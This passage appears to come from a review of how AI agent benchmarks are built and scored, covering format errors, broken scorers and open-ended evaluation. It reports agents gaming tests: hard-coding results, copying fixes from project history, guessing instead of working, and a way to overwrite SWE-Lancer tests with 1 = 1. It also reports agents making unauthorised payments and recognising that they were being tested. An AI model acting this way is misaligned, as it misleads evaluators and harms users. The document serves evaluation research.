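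All of these formats are simple. The model gives a letter, a number or a few words, often after seeing examples. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Its 1,300 items cover 21 formats for document questions and reasoning problems, and three for programming. GPT-4.1 followed the required format 86.9% of the time. The other ten models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5.1, did so between 39.9% and 65.6% of the time.

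In each of the three pairs of models tested, the version that reasoned at length before answering was worse at following formats than the version that did not. The difference was one or two points for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, but Qwen3 235B scored 39.9% with reasoning and 65.6% without it.

Familiarity with the format probably explains much of the contrast with the simpler tests. Mathematical benchmarks often have models put the final answer inside a LaTeX command, `\boxed{}`. GPT-4.1 and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 both did this correctly every time. When the instructions called for square brackets instead of curly ones, GPT-4.1 succeeded 53% of the time and Qwen3 73%. The team suspects that the models had learned specific patterns in training rather than how to follow formatting instructions in general. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may do better, but the result is a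 reason for caution when evaluators invent their own format.

A format that requires longer records makes the task harder in a different way, by asking for more information. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had models extract facts from research papers into set JSON formats. The models were much better at finding one fact, such as a sample size, than at filling in a record that linked two variables with the right statistical method and result. If a model gets each of six fields right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole record right only 74% of the time. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for partly correct records.

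### Is following the format part of the job?

Zhang, Bei and colleagues argue that following the format is part of the task, at least for businesses that pass a model's output to other software. If a program expects an invoice total in a field called "total" and the model calls it "amount", the payment may fail even though the figure is correct. In the invented example, a customer could reasonably prefer model B because its answers are usable more often.

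That is a good reason to measure how well models follow formats, but a weaker reason to let format errors lower a score that people read as a measure of research or reasoning. GPT-4.1's results with two kinds of bracket show that how well a model follows one format is a poor guide to how well it follows another, so a GAIA score is weak evidence of whether an agent will follow a business's own format. Developers can also enforce a format with software or send a faulty record back to the model, but many benchmarks allow neither.

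The argument for counting format errors as failures is strongest when the test uses the same format, software and retry rules as the product, because a format error in the test then corresponds to a failure that a customer would experience.

### Conflicting instructions

An agent can also lose marks because its instructions conflict. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer when they cannot find the information, but the harness that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used for this benchmark told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4, set the field to "false" and explained in the answer what they could not find. The scorer counted the explanation as an attempted answer and marked it wrong, which lowered the agents' precision (the share of attempted answers that were right).

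AssistantBench's tasks also warn agents not to guess. This warning sometimes led Claude Opus 4.1 to decline to answer even when it had found the right information, because it was unsure whether the information was sufficient. Other agents guessed and gained marks. The leaderboard's team thinks such instructions belong in the harness rather than the task, because instructions in the task reach every agent regardless of how its harness handles uncertainty.

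A model can also submit a refusal as its answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites a UK AISI review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model used the answer-submission tool to refuse about 30% of the tasks. Its success rate alone would have made the model look less capable than it was.

A format can let a model decline to answer. In FIREBENCH, models must reply "Skip" if they are unsure, and they also get each question again without that option. A model gets the mark if it answers a question it can solve or skips one it can't. On this test and a related set of unanswerable questions, scores ranged from 32.8% for the reasoning version of Kimi K2 to 86.0% for DeepSeek V3.1. A program can mark these answers as easily as any others, and the result shows whether a model recognises its limits, which an ordinary short-answer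 test does not.

### Separating the answer from its format

The simplest way to protect reasoning is to let the model finish it before the format applies. When Tam and colleagues had models answer in prose and then convert the answer to the required format, accuracy was nearly the same as with prose alone, though Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do both steps in one reply. The model writes freely until it produces a particular marker, after which the software allows only text that fits the format.

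Evaluators can also fix an answer's formatting. Tam and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to reformat answers that a program could not read, and scores improved. The model that reformats the answers should not see the question, or it might solve the problem itself.

Another option is a more tolerant scorer. *Memento* (2025) uses exact matching for GAIA but warns that it ignores the many ways of expressing the same answer. For other benchmarks it uses an F1 score, which in question answering usually gives partial credit for shared words. Partial credit can give a wrong answer a high score. For example, "guilty" would get two thirds of the marks when the right answer is "not guilty".

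Exact-match scoring may follow different rules in different evaluations. *Memento* describes a version of exact match that ignores articles such as "the", but GAIA's published program does not ignore them. If the expected answer is "Louvre", an answer of "the Louvre" could pass under *Memento*'s rules and fail under GAIA's. Anyone who reports an exact-match score should publish the code that produced it.

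OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* first applies rules like GAIA's, with a model judge as a fallback. This would allow "90 patients" to be marked correct while keeping most of the marking cheap and predictable. But if the judge sees only the answers that failed the exact match, its mistakes can only raise scores, and they raise weak models' scores the most. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of the answers it sees would add 1.5 points for a model with 30% of its answers wrong, and 3 points for a model with 60% wrong.

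Reporting format errors separately avoids having to choose between a strict and a tolerant score. For the invented models, a leaderboard could show this:

| Model | Answers in the right format | Strict score | Score with format errors forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 67.5% | 75% |
| B | 99% | 69.3% | 70% |

A researcher who wants to know which model solves more problems can use the last column, and a business that cannot repair faulty answers can use the strict score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* similarly separates reliability from accuracy on its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and counts robustness to changes in the task's formatting as part of reliability. A correct format is not evidence that the content is genuine, because an agent can put an invented number in the right field.

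None of this helps if the instructions are unclear. Mohl and colleagues use the term "answer format ambiguity" for tasks that fail to specify units, precision or structure, so that a correct solution may be marked wrong. They built programs that use a model to search transcripts for this and three other flaws, and estimated how many runs a person must read to rule out a common flaw. If a flaw appears in 5% of runs and a human reviewer spots it 80% of the time, the reviewer has a 4% chance of noticing it in each run. The chance of reading 75 runs without noticing the flaw is 0.96<sup>75</sup>, or just under 5%.

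Reading transcripts might still miss the problem with the astronaut question, which shows up only when an agent finds the right answer and writes it with a comma. Evaluators can catch such faults before testing any agent by writing several acceptable versions of each stored answer and a few unacceptable ones, running them all through the scoring program, and correcting the question or the program wherever a score is wrong.

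## Does a correct answer show that the model did the work?

Running deliberately bad answers through a scoring program can expose serious faults in it. ComtradeBench, a benchmark of data collection, gave a set of invented records the same score as the correct set. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, found this when they audited it. They also found that the harness performed most of the task, rather than the model.

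### A script that nearly matched the best models

ComtradeBench imitates an online service that supplies trade statistics one page at a time. An agent has to fetch every page, try again when a request fails, remove duplicate records, drop rows that contain only totals, and submit the clean records with a log of its work. The service includes deliberate faults, such as errors and repeated records. A program generates all the data from a numbered seed, so the evaluator knows which records are correct.

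On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude, leading models from different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a fixed-rule script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, both open models, got identical scores on every seed.

The scores were so close because the harness retried failed requests, paged through the results, removed duplicates and totals, and assembled and submitted the records. The model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run, so replacing it with a script made little difference.

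The scorer had a separate fault, which was that it never compared the submitted records with the true ones. Under "correctness", worth 30 of the 100 points, it checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent had declared. It gave points for robustness if the log mentioned a retry. The team put three prepared submissions through it, all with the same tidy log:

| Submission | Original score | Match with the true records |
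|---|---|---|
| The 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0.000 |

In another check, correct records scored 0.398 lower when the accompanying report contradicted them. An agent that collected everything but wrote a careless report could therefore score far below one that invented everything and wrote a tidy report.

The scorer also changed the result of one of the team's own experiments. In a plan fixed beforehand, they predicted that steadily rising difficulty would hurt agents more than constant difficulty with the same average. The original scores confirmed this for GPT-5, with a small but statistically significant difference of 0.011. When the team marked the same runs against the true records, the difference disappeared.

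### Repairing the harness and the scorer

Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They wrote a new harness that leaves every decision to the model, including when to retry and what to submit. They also replaced the score with F1, which compares the submission with the true records:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of submitted records that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true records that the agent submitted. Duplicates and totals count as errors. An agent that submits 70% of the true records and nothing else has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.7, which gives an F1 of 0.82.

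To separate the effects of the two changes, the team ran seven models in both harnesses and scored every run with both scorers. Each model did the same task, with duplicate records, five times in each harness.

| Harness | Model | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | All seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
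| New | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| New | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| New | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the old harness submitted identical records whichever model it ran. Changing only the harness gave the models different scores, but the scores were inaccurate. Llama got 0.523 without submitting any correct records, and GPT-5 scored 0.18 below Claude Sonnet 4.6 although both had submitted perfect records.

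The team concludes that neither the better scorer nor the new harness is enough alone. This is clearest for the scorer, which changed nothing in the old harness. In the new harness, which returns the decisions to the models, even the old scorer put the four models with perfect records above the other three. The new harness therefore did more than the better scorer to reveal the differences between the models.

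A larger test used both repairs, with eight models and ten runs of each of five tasks:

| Model | Average F1 | Worst of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

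The worst score depends on a single run, and GPT-5 failed completely only once. A model that fails completely in 2% of runs has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 runs without such a failure, so a good worst score is weak evidence that a model is safe from rare failures.

GPT-4o's failures were more frequent and had an identifiable cause. In a follow-up of 30 runs on the task with duplicates, it always began by requesting page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. In 14 runs it eventually requested page 1 and submitted perfect records. In the other 16 it repeated the request for page 0 several times, then submitted no records and accurately reported this in its log. The old harness handled the paging itself, so GPT-4o could not make this mistake there. The service also contributed to the failures, because it rejected the request with the same retry message that it used for temporary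 faults.

### What the harness must leave to the model

Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that applies to any agent test. A score can support a claim about a model only if

*D*<sub>claimed</sub> ⊆ *D*<sub>model</sub>,

where *D*<sub>claimed</sub> is the set of decisions that the test claims to measure and *D*<sub>model</sub> is the set that the harness leaves to the model. If a test claims to measure recovery from errors but the harness handles all the errors, the condition fails. The evaluator can then either return those decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

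Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a useful test. The team also tried an intermediate harness that turned the pages and wrote the file, so the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. Across 120 runs, none of the three models tested chose to skip, so the decision showed no difference between them. A test can distinguish models only if they choose differently and their choices affect the result.

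Leaving too much to the model causes a different problem, because low scores may then not measure how well it handles faults. The new harness required models to write out every record in one submission, at about 54 tokens per record. One task had 750 records, which would take about 40,000 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 for some models and 12,000 for others. None of the six models that attempted this task averaged more than 0.127, and the team excluded the task from the results. Llama's zeros on the other tasks are also weak evidence of how well it handles faults, because it collected about 83% of the records in the halfway harness but submitted none when it had to write them out itself.

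This evidence comes from one artificial benchmark with a few tasks, audited by its own makers, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. The team's survey of nine benchmarks suggests that scorers this bad are rare. ComtradeBench was the only one that scored only the form of an answer. GAIA's scorer accepted five correct answers and rejected five invented ones, and τ-bench's scorer rejected a run in which the team had corrupted one database entry. However, the team read the scoring code for five of the nine benchmarks without running it. One of those five, ToolBench, uses a model judge with no stored answer to check against, so it might also accept a convincing invented answer.

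### Guesses, hard-coded results and leaked examples

A scorer that checks answers properly can still accept one that the agent reached without doing the task. Besides the cases of agents finding stored answers online, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents on AssistantBench did better by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The paper describes multiple instances but doesn't estimate how common they are.

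Guessing tends to help weak models most. If a model can solve a share *s* of the tasks and guesses correctly on a share *g* of the rest, its score is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

Suppose one model can solve 40% of the tasks and another can solve 60%, and each guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. They score 55% and 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15. A fixed answer format can shrink the gap further if it leaves only a few plausible answers.

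Sometimes the harness itself reveals answers to the test. The official τ-bench repository includes a harness that shows the model worked examples before it starts a task. The leaderboard's team had spent about $1,000 testing models in this harness on airline tasks when an automated search of the logs revealed that the examples included tasks from the test. The team discarded all the results. Every model had received the same tools and examples, so the comparison was well controlled, but the scores were useless for predicting how the models would handle new customers.

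### A checklist for benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help evaluators find such faults. Its 43 items cover *task validity*, *outcome validity* and *reporting*. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes a run if and only if the agent has completed the task. The reporting items include open code, known flaws, error bars and comparison with simple baselines.

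The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The team also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications that some of them had built. These are some of the faults they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
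| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| CVE-Bench | The scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Success rate up to 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
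| WebArena | The scorer accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (general computer use) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | A leading open agent scored 28 points too low on browser tasks |

The SWE-Lancer fault shows how thorough an evaluator has to be. The benchmark's developers put the tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, replacing every test with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1. The checklist paper demonstrates the weakness but does not report that agents used it to get their published scores.

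On τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent that does nothing scores 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The agent that does nothing passes the 38% of tasks that are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. GPT-4o must have failed some of these, presumably by making changes it should have refused. So these tasks measure something useful, but the scorer can't distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that never read the request. Reporting possible and impossible requests separately would solve much of this problem, since the agent that does nothing would score 100% on the impossible requests and 0% on the possible ones.

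Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness on τ-bench's retail tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 5 of 115. Such a test takes almost no effort, yet nine of the ten benchmarks on the checklist had no published score for any trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, whose paper included results for an ordinary search engine.

A checklist misses any flaw its users don't notice. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for keeping solutions away from the agent, but a later study found an agent that had read a solution in the project's history.

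### Searching transcripts for faults

In that study, Mohl and colleagues used model-based programs, which they call scanners, to search transcripts for four kinds of flaw: unclear answer formats, access to the answer, answers that are easy to guess, and tools that fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. They adapted these categories from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

Five people helped develop the scanners by grading transcripts from 0 (no sign of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the agent passes). Real flaws were scarce, so the team also planted some in tasks to get more examples for developing the scanners. They then froze the scanners and ran them on new transcripts from five benchmarks, using two models. People graded 742 of these transcripts, including a deliberately large share of those the scanners had flagged, and the team adjusted the results for this.

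| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: correct flags | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Easily guessed answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Failed tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

"Flaws found" is the share of flawed transcripts that the scanner flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of its flags that people agreed with. F1, which combines the two, ranges from 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on failed tools to 0.74 for GPT-5.4 on easily guessed answers.

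The scanners are therefore useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read, but not for certifying a benchmark. Even these figures are uncertain, partly because people had confirmed only ten cases of failed tools. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% therefore runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them. Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. For example, GPT-5.4 often flagged missing software on CORE-Bench, where installing the software is part of the task.

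The flaws that people confirmed are more informative than the averages. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs, the last of which drew a graph, and report the labels of two lines on it. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the code for the graph and answered without running the programs. Its answer was correct but didn't show that it could reproduce the research. In other CORE-Bench tasks, agents guessed a typical result, such as a p-value below 0.05, without completing the work.

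On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched a project's version history, found the fix that the developers had later written, and copied it, including the explanatory comments. The fix was correct, so the tests passed, and it could be seen only from the transcript that the model had not worked it out itself.

It can also be hard to say what counts as doing the work. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. The key was public, so a human attacker might have known it or looked it up. Neither the scanners nor the person who graded the run clearly identified this as a flaw. Whether it matters depends on what the run is meant to show, since it is good evidence that the model can break into that application but poor evidence that it can find new weaknesses.

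Mohl and colleagues note that their transcript scanners are unsuited to finding faults in the scoring program or the environment, because these may leave no trace in the text. The scanners might have missed the fault in ComtradeBench's scorer for that reason, whereas submitting invented records exposed it at once. The scanners also find fewer loopholes when the agent attempts the task honestly. The team suggests running agents with instructions to cheat, which would reveal loopholes before an ordinary agent comes across them.

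### Which constraints take over the task

Many of the usual constraints leave the work to the model. A shared list of tools, a fresh copy of the environment and a common spending limit affect how hard a task is, but they don't complete any of it. The risk comes from helpful features of the harness, and whether they matter depends on what the evaluator wants to claim:

| What the harness does | Harmless if the test measures | Takes over if the test measures |
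|---|---|---|
| Retries failed requests | Knowledge of a subject | Recovery from errors |
| Fetches every page of results | Analysis of the data | Thoroughness in collecting it |
| Removes duplicates | Interpretation of clean data | Data cleaning |
| Puts the answer in the required format | Research or reasoning | Following a format |
| Decides what to keep from earlier steps | Short, separate tasks | Managing a long task |

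In the mountain question, for instance, automatically retrying the failed search for Scafell Pike would make sense in a test of research ability, because it removes noise, but it would spoil a test of how agents cope with unreliable tools.

An evaluator can check for this before running any model. If a simple script in the same harness scores about as well as the leading models, the test measures little of what the models do. The evaluator can also submit nothing, and then something false but well presented, to see whether the scorer checks the work. Zhang and colleagues have automated such checks, and their complete audit of three benchmarks runs in seconds.

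Other repairs have to suit the task. On SWE-bench, an evaluator can delete the part of the project's history that contains the fix. On a task like the one with the graph, the evaluator could ask for a number that doesn't exist until the programs have run, and change the input data so that the published value is wrong. A correct answer would then be much better evidence that the agent had done the work, although scoring only the answer would still miss any harm the agent did along the way.

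## What constrained tests leave unmeasured in open-ended behaviour

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that gives up on a task and to one that posts the user's credit card number online while attempting it. Tests that limit agents to a few tools and a one-line answer can miss other differences, such as whether an agent notices a problem that nobody has mentioned.

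### Bookings on the wrong card

The leaderboard's team found costly mistakes in the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | What the agent should have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | Stay within a $1,000 budget | Charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Use the right credit card | Paid with another card and could not reverse the payment |
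| o4-mini, low effort | Switch to the cheapest economy flight | Booked business class |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Refund $100 for a delay | Refunded $200 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Charge $50 for an extra bag | Charged nothing |

No real customer lost money, and the team gives examples of these mistakes without saying how common they were. All the examples come from the harness that leaked some of the test's tasks, but the leak should have made mistakes less likely, so it doesn't explain the bookings.

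A scorer that checks the airline's database can detect a payment on the wrong card. It still records only a failure, which is also what an agent gets for wrongly refusing to make the booking. Suppose a correct booking saves a company $10 of staff time and a wrong one costs $200 to put right. With *s* correct bookings and *h* wrong ones, the agent is worth 10*s* − 200*h* dollars. Two invented agents might do as follows on 100 bookings:

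| Agent | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | $700 |
| Careless | 75 | 20 | 5 | 75% | −$250 |

The careless agent would rank first on a leaderboard. Fixed tools don't cause this problem, and an evaluator could solve it by reporting wrong purchases separately. But if the scorer receives only a one-line answer, somebody has to search the logs to find those purchases.

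### Finding the right tool

In most constrained tests, the evaluator gives the agent a short list of tools that includes everything the task needs. A deployed agent may have hundreds of tools, and its operator may keep adding more. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens as the harness grows.

The experiment uses 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers work with business software, and Agents' Last Exam, a varied set of computer tasks. The harness grows in three to six stages, starting with the items that the most tasks need and adding rarer ones later, and nothing is ever removed. A task joins the test at the first stage that includes everything it requires, and the agent attempts it again at each later stage with no memory of earlier attempts. Because the model and the task stay the same, a consistent fall in success must come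 from the larger harness.

The team did this separately for tools, for skills (written procedures the agent can look up) and for helper agents, each of which handles one kind of record or file. The largest relative falls on earlier tasks were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for helper agents. An overview in the same paper gives larger falls of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The fall was by far the largest for helper agents in both sets of figures, but its size is uncertain. The 34.7% figure comes from Codex on Agents' Last Exam, where it completed only about 4% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three, with the full set of helpers.

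In the EnterpriseOps-Gym logs, agents that failed tasks they had solved earlier had often stopped calling helpers that contributed to the earlier success. Calls to new, irrelevant helpers were a less important cause of failure. A test with one fixed set of helpers would have recorded the success without showing how fragile it was.

A larger set of tools did not lower success overall. Ke and colleagues compared agents that had only the tools each task required with agents that had the full catalogue. All of them used GPT-5:

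| Benchmark | Tools available | Tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Only those required | 26.0% | 27.2 million |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Full catalogue | 30.2% | 75.8 million |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only those required | 11.6% | 82.2 million |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full catalogue | 12.2% | 100.8 million |

The gain on Agents' Last Exam is too small to mean much. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, testing with the short list understated both the agent's success rate and its token use with the full catalogue. Ke and colleagues suggest that the extra tools gave agents more ways to do the work. In ToolBottleneckBench, by contrast, a longer tool list lowered success, mostly because models hit tight token limits. The effect of a longer list therefore seems to depend on whether the extra tools are useful and whether the agent has enough tokens to consider them.

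*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, more directly measures the ability to find tools. In one condition, the prompt described every tool in full. In the other, it gave only brief descriptions, and the agent had to decide which full instructions to look up.

| Model | Full descriptions | Brief descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 29.3% | 14.0% |
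| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 22.7% | 10.0% |

GLM-5 led Qwen by 4.6 points with full descriptions and trailed it by 9.7 with brief ones. An evaluator who tested only with full descriptions would have recommended the wrong model for an assistant that has to find its own tools.

Constrained tests also tend to reset everything between tasks, so the agent can't learn from earlier ones. When Ke and colleagues let agents keep notes from practice tasks, the best method raised success on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 30.2% to 38.6% but lowered it on Agents' Last Exam from 12.2% to 10.1%. Measuring how much an agent benefits from experience therefore requires a separate test.

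### Acting without a request

A test question states what someone wants from the agent. A personal assistant may also have to notice that two appointments clash before the user does. *UniClawBench* (2026) observes that earlier agent benchmarks test isolated tasks and leave out this kind of initiative.

*Claw-Anything* uses a language model to invent a user and simulate more than three months of emails, calendar entries and other activity, including irrelevant events and contradictory information. The 200 test tasks involve ten services on average, and people checked each task. Some tasks begin with a request. In others, the agent periodically looks through the user's digital world and has to decide what to recommend.

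Agents succeeded on 25.9% of the tasks that began with a request and 6.7% of those that did not. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may come from harder problems rather than the lack of a request. Recommendations that nobody asked for are also difficult to grade. The benchmark combines fixed checks with grading by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. This grader could reject a useful suggestion that the task's designers had not expected.

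*π-Bench* (2026) has an example of a need that the user does not state at first. An assistant has to pick out the papers that matter to its user from a batch of 49 research papers. It selects papers on several of the user's broad interests but misses the ones about OpenClaw. When the user asks for those, it quickly finds three. A test that began with that request would have shown that the assistant could search the batch, but not that the user had to prompt it.

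Initiative also includes knowing when to ask a question. If an assistant has a 5% chance of booking the wrong hotel, and the mistake would cost $300, a question is worth asking as long as the interruption costs the user less than 0.05 × $300 = $15. A benchmark with no user to consult can't be used to distinguish an assistant that would waste the user's time by asking about everything from one that would never ask and sometimes make expensive mistakes.

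In *Claw-Anything*'s analysis of failures, Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than other models to ask for too much clarification or get stuck in a loop. Qwen3.6-27B more often carried out a task imprecisely or overlooked a source. The most common failure across the models was finding the relevant information but not acting on it properly. Some of those runs might have passed a test that required only the information.

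### Work with no single right answer

METR (2026) investigated whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches from five models and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

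The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Nearly a third of the original gap may therefore be due to strict or inconsistent reviewing that also affected human work.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review, and METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap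 may have changed.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a maintainer's standards part of the scoring. Their company, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks. In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of the project and one reported issue, then works alone in an isolated environment. These conditions are quite controlled, but the agent has much more freedom in what it produces than on a short-answer test.

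For each task, the maintainer lists requirements that a patch must meet and others that only improve its score. A patch that fails any essential requirement gets zero. Programs check whether the code works, whether it breaks anything and whether it changes more files than necessary. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where the tests should fail. A language model judges qualities that are harder to define, such as readability.

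One task asks for a single function to handle all of a program's warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same message either way, but if a maintainer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of this one. The patch therefore fails an essential requirement, although it would have passed a test that compared the messages. Another maintainer might have considered this a minor fault, so its score of zero partly reflects one project's standards.

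Fixed tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects often check for one particular solution and can reject other valid ones. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt some tests to details of the agent's code, such as the names it chose. Each task's author also tries to make the scorer accept a bad solution and reject a good alternative. METR found little sign of overly strict tests in its own sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

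The new version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has higher standards and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. Models that had scored close together moved apart:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
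| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The two versions differ in their projects, kinds of task, standards and size, so the results don't show which change widened the gap.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The highest success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% by November 2026. Evaluators can therefore track progress on work with no single right answer if they pay people to judge it.

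### Wide permissions

In 2026 OpenAI published cases of misconduct by its own agents. A restricted test can reveal a particular kind of misconduct only if the agent has the access it would need. In *Claw-Anything*, removing the tools for reaching other services reduced success on tasks that needed several services from 24.0% to zero. This was unavoidable, since those tasks required the missing tools. Similarly, an agent that can't reach a user's bank account can't misuse it, so its good conduct in the test doesn't show what it would do with access.

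Access alone isn't enough if the misconduct is rare. If an agent misbehaves in a share *q* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an agent commits some form of misconduct in one of every 1,000 runs, on average, a test with 200 runs has about an 18% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. Those 3,000 runs cost less in a constrained test than in an open-world evaluation. But if the constrained test's tool list makes the misconduct impossible, the rate is zero and more runs won't help. An evaluator who wants to find rare misconduct therefore needs both a simulated environment with wide permissions and enough money to run it many times.

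Kapoor and colleagues report that reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit without doing what the evaluator intended, is common when agents run unsupervised in open-world evaluations. Experts often detect it by close reading, which is how they found the invented phone number in the App Store experiment.

### Do agents recognise a test?

An agent that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. The logs behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* include one clear case of an agent recognising a test. While working on an AssistantBench task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the benchmark's data on Hugging Face and noted that it was for testing AI agents.

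In that case, a web page revealed that the task was a test. The log doesn't show whether the agent would have recognised this from a short tool list or a required answer format. Both are plausible clues, since few people ask an assistant to end with a set phrase and a number without units, but one log isn't enough to establish that models use them.

An evaluator could give agents the same task with and without the answer template, or with a short and a long tool list, and compare how they act. The extra tools would have to leave the task equally easy, because a change in difficulty might also change how agents act. Counting how often agents mention a test would be less reliable, because a model might recognise one without mentioning it.

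### Do constrained scores predict open-ended performance?

Despite these omissions, scores on constrained tests could still be useful if the models that score well also do well on open-ended work. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it compares a narrower test with a somewhat broader one.

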